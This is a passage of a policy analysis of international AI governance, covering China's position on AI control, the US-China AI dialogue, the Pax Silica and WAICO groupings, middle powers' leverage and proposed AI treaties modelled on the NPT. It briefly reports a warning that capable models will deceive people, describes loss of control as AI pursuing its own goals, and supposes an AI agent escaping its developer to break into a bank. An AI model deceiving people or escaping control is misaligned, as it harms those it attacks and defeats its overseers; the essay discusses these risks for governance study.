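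China also has a counterpart to Britain's AISI, called the China AI Safety and Development Association. Its leaders include the computer scientist Andrew Yao, who has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. Several of the strongest statements in MIRI's collection come from Yao and other academics, who don't speak for the government.

MIRI wants a treaty and chose quotations that support one. It quotes Xi's call in Shanghai to keep AI under human control but leaves out his next sentence, in which he objected to stretching the idea of national security. Xi seems to want protection against dangerous AI without giving Washington another reason to restrict Chinese companies. The officials in MIRI's collection ask for shared rules, warning systems and a role for the United Nations, but none accepts a cap on how powerful a model China may train.

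Still, in the Shanghai speech Xi spoke of measures to "forestall loss of control", which Arcesati identifies as his first known use of the phrase about AI. He had applied it to future technologies in general at a Politburo session in January. Arcesati thinks Xi may not mean the same thing as Western safety researchers, who use the phrase for AI that pursues its own goals against people's wishes. Chinese officials have also used "control" to cover political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology.

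Another contributor to the forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, suggests that the language changed because Chinese companies might now build very powerful models themselves. When Chinese models were well behind, the danger from such models seemed distant, and rules for particular applications seemed sufficient. Lu also points out that a country hoping to lead on AI governance has to address other countries' worries, and she leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic. So far China makes only modest demands of the companies that build the underlying models. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies can publish. Such requirements would be better evidence of concern than the speech was, because they would burden Chinese companies.

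### The dialogue with Washington

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026, and the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI. They settled more of the details at the September summit in Washington. Berkowitz reported on 26 September that a White House fact sheet had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November, and a direct channel for AI incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow.

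It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. A hotline is most useful when both sides already know what they will report. Suppose an AI agent escaped from a Chinese company and broke into an American bank. Beijing might want to tell Washington that it had not ordered an attack, but doing so would also reveal a weakness in a leading Chinese model. Without agreed rules, officials would have to weigh that trade-off during the crisis.

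On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two governments to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in charge. He also warned against illusions about their differences. The exchange would be useful, and it would not require either country to accept a lower rank or train a smaller model.

Trump and Xi met again the following week, around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards in a television interview that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this understanding, so his account is the only public source for it. The understanding is much broader than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but also much vaguer.

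The main uncertainty is what "involved" means, because the word covers both an officer who studies an AI system's recommendation for an hour and one who approves a hundred targets in a minute. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, supports the idea but warns that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine unless the two countries define which decisions people must make. He says the Chinese army has tried to use AI to decide faster than its enemies. A strict rule would deny it that advantage, so Chinese acceptance of a written version would be more impressive.

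In Shenzhen, Trump also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. The meetings have given the two countries a place to talk and a way to send warnings, and their leaders have reportedly agreed on a principle for military use. No published agreement between the countries limits the training of frontier models or lets either inspect the other's data centres.

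### Which bargains China might accept

A treaty that permanently barred China from frontier development while the United States continued would contradict almost everything Xi has said about technology since 2013. It would leave China dependent on a supplier he doesn't trust, and people in China would see it as an unequal treaty. Promises of generous access would not help much, since he has long argued that nobody sells core technologies. Even a temporary ban on China alone would be hard to accept, because a country that believes its opportunity is fleeting will think five years is too long to sit out.

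Xi's account gives China a reason to fear falling behind other countries, but no particular reason to fear a pause that also stops them. His remarks on loss of control and his objections to putting one country's security first are compatible with a limit that applies to everyone. But the same speeches show that he wants more than equality. The 2017 plan aims for world leadership by 2030, and an equal limit would take away China's chance of a lead.

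The design of the limit would also matter. If each country froze its stock of AI chips at the present level, the rule would sound equal but would preserve the American advantage in compute. Beijing could reasonably call that permanent junior status. A common ceiling on the capability of new models would be much better for China, because its companies could catch up once American models stopped improving. That ceiling might be harder for Washington to accept than for Beijing, because the United States would be giving up its lead.

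## Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organisation: what junior states are offered now

A common ceiling on frontier models is so far only an idea, but countries without frontier AI can already join two much looser groupings. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, and China founded the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2026. Neither Pax Silica's declarations nor China's summary of the WAICO agreement includes a commitment by members to forgo frontier development or a guarantee that they will have access to a frontier model.

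### What Pax Silica offers

Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration at its launch, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the American think tank ITIF. They were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement.

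The closest thing to a guarantee is the statement in the Pax Silica declaration, reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, that the signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the technologies shaping the AI economy. They list frontier models among the areas where they hope to cooperate, but they don't define a trusted partner or provide any remedy if access fails.

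*Pax Silica*, from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, calls the declaration a non-binding statement of intent with no new policy on chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sees a reversal of the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan to ration American chip exports by country that Washington rescinded in May 2025. Carnegie also notes that the promised access has no licensing requirements yet. That means less paperwork, but it also leaves a rejected customer with no rule to appeal to.

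Membership of Pax Silica didn't help Britain, Japan or South Korea when Washington suspended foreign access to Anthropic's two models on 12 June. Surprisingly, the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) is dated 25 June, when the suspension was still in force.

New members probably had other reasons to sign. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports that the countries behind the AI Opportunity Statement agreed to expand access to computing power and make it easier to invest venture capital across borders. The US government also announced a programme with Stanford University to train engineers from Pax Silica countries.

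On 15 November the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints in full. They agreed to protect sensitive technologies, including know-how and the means of making chips, and the ports, power supplies and data networks that AI supply chains need. Access to new technology appears only in the preamble. They also plan five working groups, including one on adopting AI in important industries, so more specific benefits may follow. An American official expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

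### What WAICO offers

WAICO has a firmer legal form because its members signed a treaty creating an international organisation. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) counts 29 founders, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also names Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela. Five more countries, including Vietnam and Iran, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

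The ministry's summary lists the organisation's aims as cooperation, global governance and the safe and fair development of AI. It does not mention chips, models or money.

Most of China's practical help doesn't depend on WAICO membership. Anyone can download Chinese open-weight models. China has also given official grants and loans for projects that use or support AI to at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, according to a count by the research group AidData cited in the Indian newspaper Business Standard. That is more than twice the number of known WAICO signatories.

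| | NPT, for a state without nuclear weapons | Pax Silica | WAICO, as China summarises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Treaty | Non-binding declarations | Treaty creating an organisation |
| What a member gives up | Nuclear weapons | No technology, though Washington objects to membership of Chinese initiatives | Nothing stated |
| Access to technology | A right to civil nuclear energy, with no right to delivery | Members will "endeavor" to provide it | Cooperation in general terms |
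| Restraint by the leaders | A promise to negotiate on disarmament | None | None stated |
| Inspection | IAEA safeguards | None | None stated |

The NPT's wording on access was only slightly stronger than Pax Silica's. NPT members gained more from the treaty's other terms. Inspectors gave each member some assurance about its neighbours, while neither AI grouping limits what anyone can build. *R*, the reduction in shared risk in the acceptance test, is therefore close to zero for both groupings. But a state that joins keeps whatever chance it had of reaching the frontier, so even small benefits could justify signing. The main drawback is that joining one grouping may damage relations with the leader of the other.

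### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s and received security assurances from the United States, Russia and Britain. It has signed up with both leading AI powers but has no comparable assurance from either.

Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington in June. He hoped for investment, technology transfer and new industries such as semiconductors and batteries, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan joins U.S.-led Pax Silica initiative*. Three weeks later he was in Shanghai to sign the WAICO agreement. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* quotes President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev as saying there that no country should remain "only a consumer of artificial intelligence".

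Kazakhstan has a lot to gain from both sides. This year it signed an investment deal involving Nvidia, worth up to $10 billion, for a "data centre valley". Local officials put Chinese direct investment in 2025 at a record $2.8 billion.

Washington soon objected. In August, Reuters described a draft American letter to the 35 countries behind the AI Opportunity Statement, according to RTVI, a Russian-language broadcaster. The draft said signing Pax Silica was incompatible with "duplicative" initiatives. Reuters couldn't establish whether officials would send it in that form. But the State Department has since said publicly that countries "can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica" while taking a substantive part in initiatives with a competing vision, Business Standard reports. Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said China opposes closed and exclusive groupings, according to VOA's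 *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

A hypothetical example shows when a country gains from hedging between American and Chinese AI. Suppose American AI is worth 100 a year to the country and Chinese AI is worth 80, and each supplier has a 10 per cent chance of cutting it off. Relying on the American supplier alone is worth 90 on average, and adding the Chinese one as a backup raises that to about 97. If Washington dislikes the backup and becomes more likely to cut the country off, hedging is still the better choice until that risk passes about 36 per cent. If Chinese AI is worth only 40, the limit is about 16 per cent. The greater the advantage of American AI, the smaller the threat Washington needs to deter hedging.

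A country can use Chinese models as a backup without joining WAICO. Business Standard reports that the Saudi company Humain has built a platform on a Chinese open model while the kingdom buys Nvidia chips, and a Kyoto professor expects Japan to use cheap Chinese models for lower-risk work. By also signing up to WAICO, Kazakhstan mainly gains a voice in the organisation and goodwill in Beijing. Those may be worth having, but signing also makes its hedge more visible to Washington.

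By late October, RUSI had still found no other Pax Silica signatory in WAICO. Indonesia, a WAICO member, wants to work with both sides, and Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, is considering joining WAICO. If Singapore joins and keeps good access to American technology, the State Department's warning will look much less serious.

### Four worlds for a middle power

The value of either offer depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment essay, bases its advice on how fast the frontier advances and on the "frontier premium", a term it introduces. Together, these two variables define four possible worlds.

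The most dangerous scenario is "Chokepoint World", in which progress is fast and the premium is large. One or a few companies build systems that others can't easily copy. Large amounts of compute bring large gains, developers learn to prevent distillation, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. Washington then has the means and the motive to restrict the best models, as it briefly did in June. The essay advises middle powers to control a part of the supply chain that the leaders need.

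The table puts the essay's other three names beside the combinations they fit best. Its figures are invented. They are based on AI contributing 3 per cent of a country's output if progress is slow and 40 per cent if it is fast. A country that has to use cheap or open alternatives loses a tenth of that contribution if the premium is small and half if it is large.

| World | Progress | Frontier premium | Output lost by using alternatives | What should help most |
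|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | 0.3% | Getting ordinary companies to use cheap AI well |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | 1.5% | Negotiating access for the work that needs the best models |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | 4% | Reorganising the economy quickly around AI that everybody can get |
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | 20% | Controlling something the leaders can't replace |

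The harm from junior status ranges from small in the first world to ruinous in the last. In Transform or Die, the greater danger is failing to adopt AI at all, which would mean losing the full 40 per cent. This could happen to France even if Mistral led the world in AI.

The two variables are related, as Winter-Levy and his co-authors acknowledge. If capability doubles every year, a model six months behind has about 70 per cent of the leader's capability. If it doubles every three months, a model with the same lag has only a quarter. Faster progress can therefore turn a harmless delay into a large premium, even if followers copy as quickly as before.

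A country may badly need the newest model for cyber defence even if its accountants can do without it. Leicht's *A roadmap for AI middle powers* argued in early 2025 that dependence is survivable while AI remains mainly civilian, because countries can trade for what they need, but becomes dangerous once they need near-frontier AI to resist attack and the leaders in AI restrict access to it for security reasons. The cyber tests of 2026 suggest that this has started to happen.

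In almost every scenario, the Carnegie essay recommends looking for supply-chain leverage. It cites Taiwan's early investment in semiconductors and China's in electric vehicles as big bets that paid off. But these are famous successes, and other big bets failed, such as Brazil's protected computer industry.

### How long leverage would last

ASML's chip-printing machines are probably the strongest leverage any middle power has, and a competitor would need years to reproduce them. But a Dutch export ban would take effect slowly, because chip factories could keep running the machines they already own until they needed parts or repairs. The United States, by contrast, can cut off access to its AI models in an evening. It could also retaliate against ASML directly, because the company makes its light sources in California.

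South Korea's memory chips would give it leverage sooner, since every new AI processor needs them and stocks run down. That leverage probably wouldn't last as long, because the American company Micron makes the same kind of memory and could expand production.

A mine gives a country leverage only until somebody opens another or finds a substitute. That can take a decade, so minerals are more useful in a short dispute than in a long one. China's hold on critical minerals is unusually strong because it refines them as well as mining them. Kazakhstan has large deposits but far less control.

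Electricity and building sites matter more now that data centres have become politically contentious in the United States. Like Leicht, Forethought suggests trading data-centre sites for guaranteed access, which it thinks would also strengthen AI companies against their own government. A host gains some leverage once a company has paid for the building, but a company with another source of electricity could probably replace the site in a year or so. The host could seize the building, but it couldn't run a model the owner had erased.

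Skilled manufacturing is harder to replace. German and Japanese factories have experience that nobody has fully written down, and at an ordinary pace of change that advantage could last for decades. It would shrink sooner if manufacturers handed detailed production data to an American AI company, as Caffarra fears.

Most of this leverage would weaken fastest in Chokepoint World, where middle powers need it most. AI good enough to threaten their position might also help the leaders design a rival to ASML's machines or run a factory without German engineers. A government that wants to trade its leverage for guaranteed access should probably do so early.

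Using leverage openly would be risky. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* discusses threatening to withhold ASML machines to protect a joint frontier project from American pressure. It describes tariffs, less intelligence sharing and limits on Nvidia chips or AI coding tools as possible American responses to such a project. South Korea, which depends on American troops, would find such retaliation hard to bear.

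Pax Silica makes such threats even more awkward, because the San Francisco signatories support coordinated efforts against economic coercion and supply-chain disruption, and a Korean halt in memory exports would be both. Members are therefore pooling their leverage against China while making that leverage harder to use against the United States. In return, their partners promise only to "endeavor" to share.

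### Acting together

Brookings argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that middle powers can preserve real technological choice by working together. A single country is easy to punish, but Washington would have much more to lose from punishing the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea if they acted together.

Suppose each of the three states values guaranteed access at 10 and American retaliation as a loss of 3. Each gains 7 if they stay together. But Washington could offer South Korea its own guarantee, with no retaliation, and South Korea would then do better by leaving. The other two would have to make their threat without South Korea's memory chips. A coalition would need to decide in advance how to respond to such an offer, perhaps by promising to replace whatever Washington took from a loyal member.

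Middle powers have so far cooperated mostly on safety. On 21 September, the leaders of Norway and Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) with 18 other countries and the European Commission. Kazakhstan signed this too. The signatories asked companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments for shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crossed a capability threshold. They added that these measures should not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits.

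Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Unlike the IAEA, an AI inspectorate would have to work mainly in the leading states, but neither the United States nor China signed the call for the new body. The signatories didn't threaten to withhold anything if the leading states ignored them.

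Britain was also absent. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to help coordinate the others and notes that it will hold the G20 presidency in 2027. On 12 November Britain and Norway issued their own statement on compute, defence and AI security.

Three days earlier, six countries had signed a *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) with companies that included Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. They agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive findings. This could help a junior state judge the danger from models it can't build, but the declaration gives that state no right to use them.

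Canada and Norway have gone a little further towards sharing resources. In the Norwegian Government's *Bilateral joint statement*, they agreed to explore wider access to computing power and cooperation on frontier models.

None of these efforts yet brings together the countries with the most leverage. The Netherlands signed both the September call and the Paris declaration. Japan and South Korea signed neither, though they did both sign the San Francisco Declaration.

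## Proposed AI treaties compared with the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The agreements that junior states can sign today leave every country free to build whatever AI it can. Several published proposals would limit that freedom. Four of them cover most of the range, from a scheme modelled on the NPT to a ban that would also apply to the United States and China.

### Four proposals

Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University proposed the treaty closest to the NPT, the Secure Chips Agreement, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Its members would sell advanced AI chips in quantity only to states that regulate frontier AI to an international standard, and a new agency modelled on the IAEA would check that those states met it. No state would have to promise not to build frontier AI. But Belfield expected that a frontier training run could need about 5 gigawatts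 of electricity by 2030, after hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, so most of the states that qualified for the chips couldn't afford to build frontier AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on threats instead of a treaty. It argues that a great power would sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI, by hacking the project or, in the worst case, attacking its data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Its plan also includes nonproliferation, but aimed at terrorists and small pariah states.

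The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. These limits are strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the proposed maximum. The United States and China would form an Executive Council to govern the agreement and could add other powerful states later.

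Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants the leading AI companies to slow down without stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that they let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes his four possible levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable, and wanted Washington to negotiate while "holding the line on export controls".

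| | Secure Chips Agreement | Superintelligence Strategy | MIRI's draft | Pacing the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may build frontier AI | States that meet the standard | Great powers, unless one tries to dominate | Nobody | Today's developers, more slowly |
| Who abstains | States that fail the standard, for lack of chips | Terrorists and pariah states, under compulsion | Every member | Nobody, though China faces chip controls |
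| What abstainers receive | A chance to qualify later | Nothing | Security, and AI infrastructure for permitted uses | For China, some data on AI incidents |
| Verification | Chip registry, audits and security features inside chips | Spying, chip tracking and openness about data centres | Chip inspections, interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence | Evaluators inside companies, but no settled method for China |
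| Duration and exit | Open-ended; a state that stops complying loses new chips but can requalify | As long as the threats are credible; no treaty to leave | Until AI is safe, possibly decades; outsiders face chip controls and possibly sabotage | Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two"; companies can drop voluntary promises |

None of the proposed AI treaties compared here includes the NPT's basic bargain, in which states forgo nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. Belfield's proposal comes closest, and he expects it to draw the same complaint as the NPT, that it divides states unfairly. He thinks large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent the limits, and that China would probably stay outside the proposed agency.

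### The commitment problem

All these arrangements depend on promises about the future, and some of the governments making them may become much stronger in the meantime. The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 that states could usually avoid the losses of a war by agreeing to what the war would have decided, but that a state whose power is growing can't be trusted to honour the agreement once it is stronger. Robert Powell argued in 2006 that this commitment problem underlies several other supposed causes of war, and that it is worst when power shifts quickly and by a large amount.

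Suppose a leader and a follower have 100 to divide each year. If they compete, the race wastes 20 and each gets 40. The leader offers the follower 50 a year to stop developing frontier AI, which would leave both better off. But after a year of not developing it, the follower has fallen so far behind that competing would bring it only 10. The leader can then cut the follower's share to 10, and the follower would gain nothing by refusing.

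If the deal lasts one year beyond the first, the follower gets 60 by signing (50 in the first year and 10 in the second) and 80 by competing. The leader could close this gap by giving the follower 70 in the first year, and would still do well. If the deal lasts ten years beyond the first, the follower gets 440 by competing. Its ten later years under the treaty are worth only 100, so the leader would have to give it 340 in the first year, when there is only 100 to divide.

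In general, let *w* be what the follower can get each year by competing now, *v* what it could get by competing after it has stopped, and *n* the number of later years. The first payment must be at least

*w + n(w − v)*

With these numbers, no first payment is large enough if *n* is greater than two. The difficulty remains even if the leader is sincere, because a different government may be in office by then.

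The example assumes that the leader takes everything it can. Real governments also care about reputation and trade, and junior states may play the United States and China off against each other. These factors would leave the follower with more than 10, but they are hard to write into a treaty.

The problem was much milder under the NPT because giving up nuclear weapons hardly reduced *v*. West Germany and Japan kept their industries and American protection, and extra warheads gave the superpowers little more power over them. If signing had cut *v* from 40 to 38 instead of to 10, the follower would have needed 90 at the start to accept a deal lasting 25 more years, and the leader could have provided it. The nuclear powers never disarmed as Article VI envisaged, but most members could accept this because their prosperity didn't depend on disarmament.

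A state that expects to lose power may also act before that happens. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that Bertrand Russell, who generally opposed war, was willing after 1945 to threaten the Soviet Union with one before it had the bomb. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a similar warning about AI from FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine. If Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American projects while it still could. A treaty that made China weaker each year would give it the same reason to act early.

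### What could make the promise believable

The obvious remedy is to give the junior state something it can keep. Suppose Germany had a large data centre on its own territory and its own copy of a good model, so that after giving up frontier development it could get 30 by itself instead of 10. The largest possible first payment would then be enough for six later years instead of two.

Such a data centre has to keep working even if the supplier objects. Belfield suggests that governments could require AI chips to report their location or accept remote enforcement, which would help inspectors find smuggled chips. But if Washington alone controlled the enforcement, it could disable chips in Frankfurt as easily as it could cut off a rented model. Belfield also lists "multiparty control" as a possible feature, and Germany would be much better protected if disabling the chips required both German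 and American approval.

Shared control extends this idea to the model itself. Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models through a joint project between governments and companies. A vote in the project would be worth little if the United States could expel its partners and carry on alone, so each partner would need its own copy of the model and somewhere to run it. Each extra copy would also be another target for thieves. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company met the third of the research organisation RAND's five security levels, the level that would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

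Staged delivery limits how much either side can lose if the other breaks the deal. If the follower gave up its capabilities in ten equal steps, with a payment at each, and the leader stopped paying after three, the follower could still get 31 a year, instead of the 10 it would get if it had given up everything at once. For a related reason, Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China begin with transparency and confidence-building measures, which would demand little of either, before accepting stricter limits.

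Staging works less well when one side's concessions last longer than the other's. A country that disbanded its frontier research team in return for chips would need newer chips within a few years, while rebuilding the team might take much longer. It would do better to keep part of the team until the last stage, or to ask for things that stay useful longer, such as trained engineers and power stations.

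A symmetric limit addresses the cause of the problem by limiting how much the leader's power grows. But equal limits on training would not make countries equal. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at about 5. Hendrycks and colleagues think national power will come to depend on how many chips a country has for running AI, as well as on how good its models are. Even if all three had the same model, the United States could run about five times as many copies as China and fifteen times as many as the EU.

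Members would also need a way to check that the limit was being kept. Amodei compares a speed limit on AI that improves itself to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which Washington and Moscow capped their missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because nobody could reliably detect them from a distance.

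Scher and colleagues have a better answer to this than Amodei, because they would limit the number of operations and put inspectors beside the chips. The largest cluster they would leave unmonitored, equivalent to 16 Nvidia H100s, would need about two years or more to perform 10^24 operations. Inspectors could therefore miss one such cluster without much danger, but missing a data centre with thousands of chips would be a serious failure.

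China could also credibly threaten to sabotage an American project that broke the agreement, a remedy that most countries, including Brazil, don't have. Even that threat would weaken if China accepted junior status, since cyber sabotage increasingly depends on good AI.

### The same bargain for China and for a middle power

In the earlier invented example of the acceptance test, the promised benefits were worth a fixed 20. But if those benefits consist of access to frontier AI, they should be worth more when a state loses more by going without it. Suppose that access, if delivered, recovers half of what a state loses by being junior, and that the chance of delivery is again 50 per cent. Lower shared risk and the exit option are still worth 6 together.

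The table gives the middle power no chance of reaching the frontier by itself and China an even chance.

| | Being junior costs 60 | Being junior costs 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of access | 15 | 30 |
| Lower shared risk and exit option | 6 | 6 |
| Value of the whole package | 21 | 36 |
| What the middle power gives up by signing | 0 | 0 |
| **Middle power's net result** | **Gains 21** | **Gains 36** |
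| What China gives up by signing | 30 | 60 |
| **China's net result** | **Loses 9** | **Loses 24** |

Doubling the cost of being junior makes the middle power keener to sign and China more determined to refuse. If *a* is the share of the loss that access would recover, the net value of signing is

*(pa − q)(F − J) + R + X*

A larger loss from lagging, *F − J*, therefore makes the treaty more attractive to a state whose chance of reaching the frontier, *q*, is below *pa*, which is 25 per cent here, and less attractive to a state whose chance is above it. Both countries could lose more from junior status in AI than from going without nuclear weapons and still make opposite decisions about the treaty.

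The dividing line depends on how reliable the promise is. If the chance of delivery is 90 per cent, the line rises to 45 per cent, which is still below China's assumed chance. If the chance of delivery is 20 per cent, which may be more realistic after the suspension of June 2026, the line falls to 10 per cent. The middle power would then still gain 18 by signing in the high-cost case, half as much as before.

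Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, also expects China to reject any deal that would make it permanently second. He wants the United States to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual agreement. In the high-cost case, if throttling cut China's chance of reaching the frontier to 20 per cent, China would give up only 24 by signing and gain a package worth 36. But the threat could easily backfire. If Beijing also concluded from it that America had only a one-in-ten chance of delivering the promised access, the package would be worth 12 and China would still refuse. Salib's mutual deal would be easier for China to accept because it would slow the United States too, as long as China believed the United States would actually slow down.

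China's actual chance is hard to estimate, partly because it depends on American companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. A treaty that stopped them from following it would reduce *q*, though Beijing may think its chance is higher.

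The table makes these proposals look slightly better for a middle power than they are, because some would also restrict what it can do now. The ban drafted by Scher and colleagues would stop French or Indian companies from training new models well behind the frontier, including any that needed as much computation as DeepSeek-R1. The New Indian Express warns that every measure Amodei supports to slow China would also slow other countries, including India. A middle power should therefore ask for access to the best permitted models and freedom to adapt older ones.

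A middle power should also ask for a say in the rules. The Executive Council would start with just the United States and China, and Amodei would begin with companies in democracies. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* mainly warns that a system excluding much of the world will struggle with verification and legitimacy. Middle powers, especially those that host large data centres or make chip equipment, could offer help with inspections in return for seats.

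### The case against a nonproliferation model

One good argument against the nuclear comparison is that AI is harder to withhold than fissile material. Anyone can copy a model file at almost no cost, but someone who copies a bomb design still has to obtain the fissile material.

Belfield replies that chips are easier to control than nuclear goods. Each sensitive item on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced AI chips have at most three. He also wants to control fewer than one in 400,000 chips, so the rules would not affect phones or ordinary computers.

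His answer is convincing about new frontier models but weaker about existing ones. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched in five years with about 4 × 10^23, which is below the legal maximum they propose. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has not fallen at a similar rate. The research restrictions they propose would slow this decline in computation and might cover only thousands or tens of thousands of specialists. A government could check on that many people, but many would resent it, and some might continue their research in private.

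Any AI ban would forgo more civilian benefits than the NPT's ban on nuclear weapons does. A halt to frontier AI might delay medicines as well as cyber weapons. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He sells AI and may be too optimistic, but even a modest chance that he is right would make a pause of several decades a major sacrifice. Scher and colleagues accept part of this loss, but they would let people keep using existing AI and develop narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

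Rules can also protect those who are already ahead. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler's argument that industries usually capture their own regulators, and adds that a system of safety certificates would freeze the ranking of companies on the day it began. Anthropic is near the top of that ranking. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which accused Amodei of trying to preserve America's "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology. His support for export controls makes that accusation easy to believe in Beijing, and Anthropic has said that democracies must lead in AI.

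Many American critics have the opposite worry, that restraint would help China, and Amodei shares it. According to Bauschard, he thinks companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. That limit makes his own aim hard to reach, because he wants an extra year or two and the lead is about seven months. If American companies worked at half speed while Chinese ones kept their normal pace, the lead would disappear after 14 months, and the slowdown would have provided only seven extra months.

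ChinaTalk argues that if American AI companies slowed down, Chinese companies would too, because they would have fewer new American models to learn from. It estimates that limits on American companies' computing power or methods would reduce their lead but probably not eliminate it, and that longer safety tests before release might not reduce it at all.

This is a fairly strong reply to the claim that any restraint gives China the lead. It makes a modest American slowdown possible without a treaty, though probably not one as long as Amodei wants. As a side effect, the free Chinese models that middle powers rely on would probably improve more slowly.

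Bauschard objects more broadly that leading in AI models is only a small part of national power. A country with slightly worse models may still have better factories, more electricity or stronger alliances, and people who warn of a Chinese lead seldom explain which of these advantages that lead would overcome. If he is right, *F − J* is smaller than either side in the race assumes, and both could accept a compromise more easily. The cyber tests of 2026 are a partial exception, because a few months' lead in cyber capability could decide whether an attack succeeded.

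### Shared catastrophic risk

Supporters of a treaty reply that these comparisons leave out the most important item, the risk of human extinction. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put this risk from future AI at around 10 per cent, and argue that even this should be enough to make governments act. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts it at 10 to 20 per cent within thirty years, according to The Korea Times.

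In the acceptance test, this danger belongs in *R*, the reduction in shared risk. Suppose a country's loss from a catastrophe would be 1,000, ten times the value of being at the frontier. The figure of 5 used for *R* so far would then mean that a country's signature lowers the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point. If the loss from being junior is 60, China should sign once the reduction reaches 1.4 points. If the total chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, the treaty would have to remove only about a seventh of it.

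But a treaty that stopped only China might not achieve even that, because American companies would still be building the systems that Scher and colleagues fear. Limiting the number of nuclear states made the world safer even though five kept their weapons, because a warhead does little harm unless somebody fires it or has an accident with it. But if building very powerful AI is itself the main danger, leaving one country free to do it leaves most of the danger in place. A symmetric limit that lowered the risk by 5 points would be worth 50 to China, more than the 30 it would give up, even without any promise of access.

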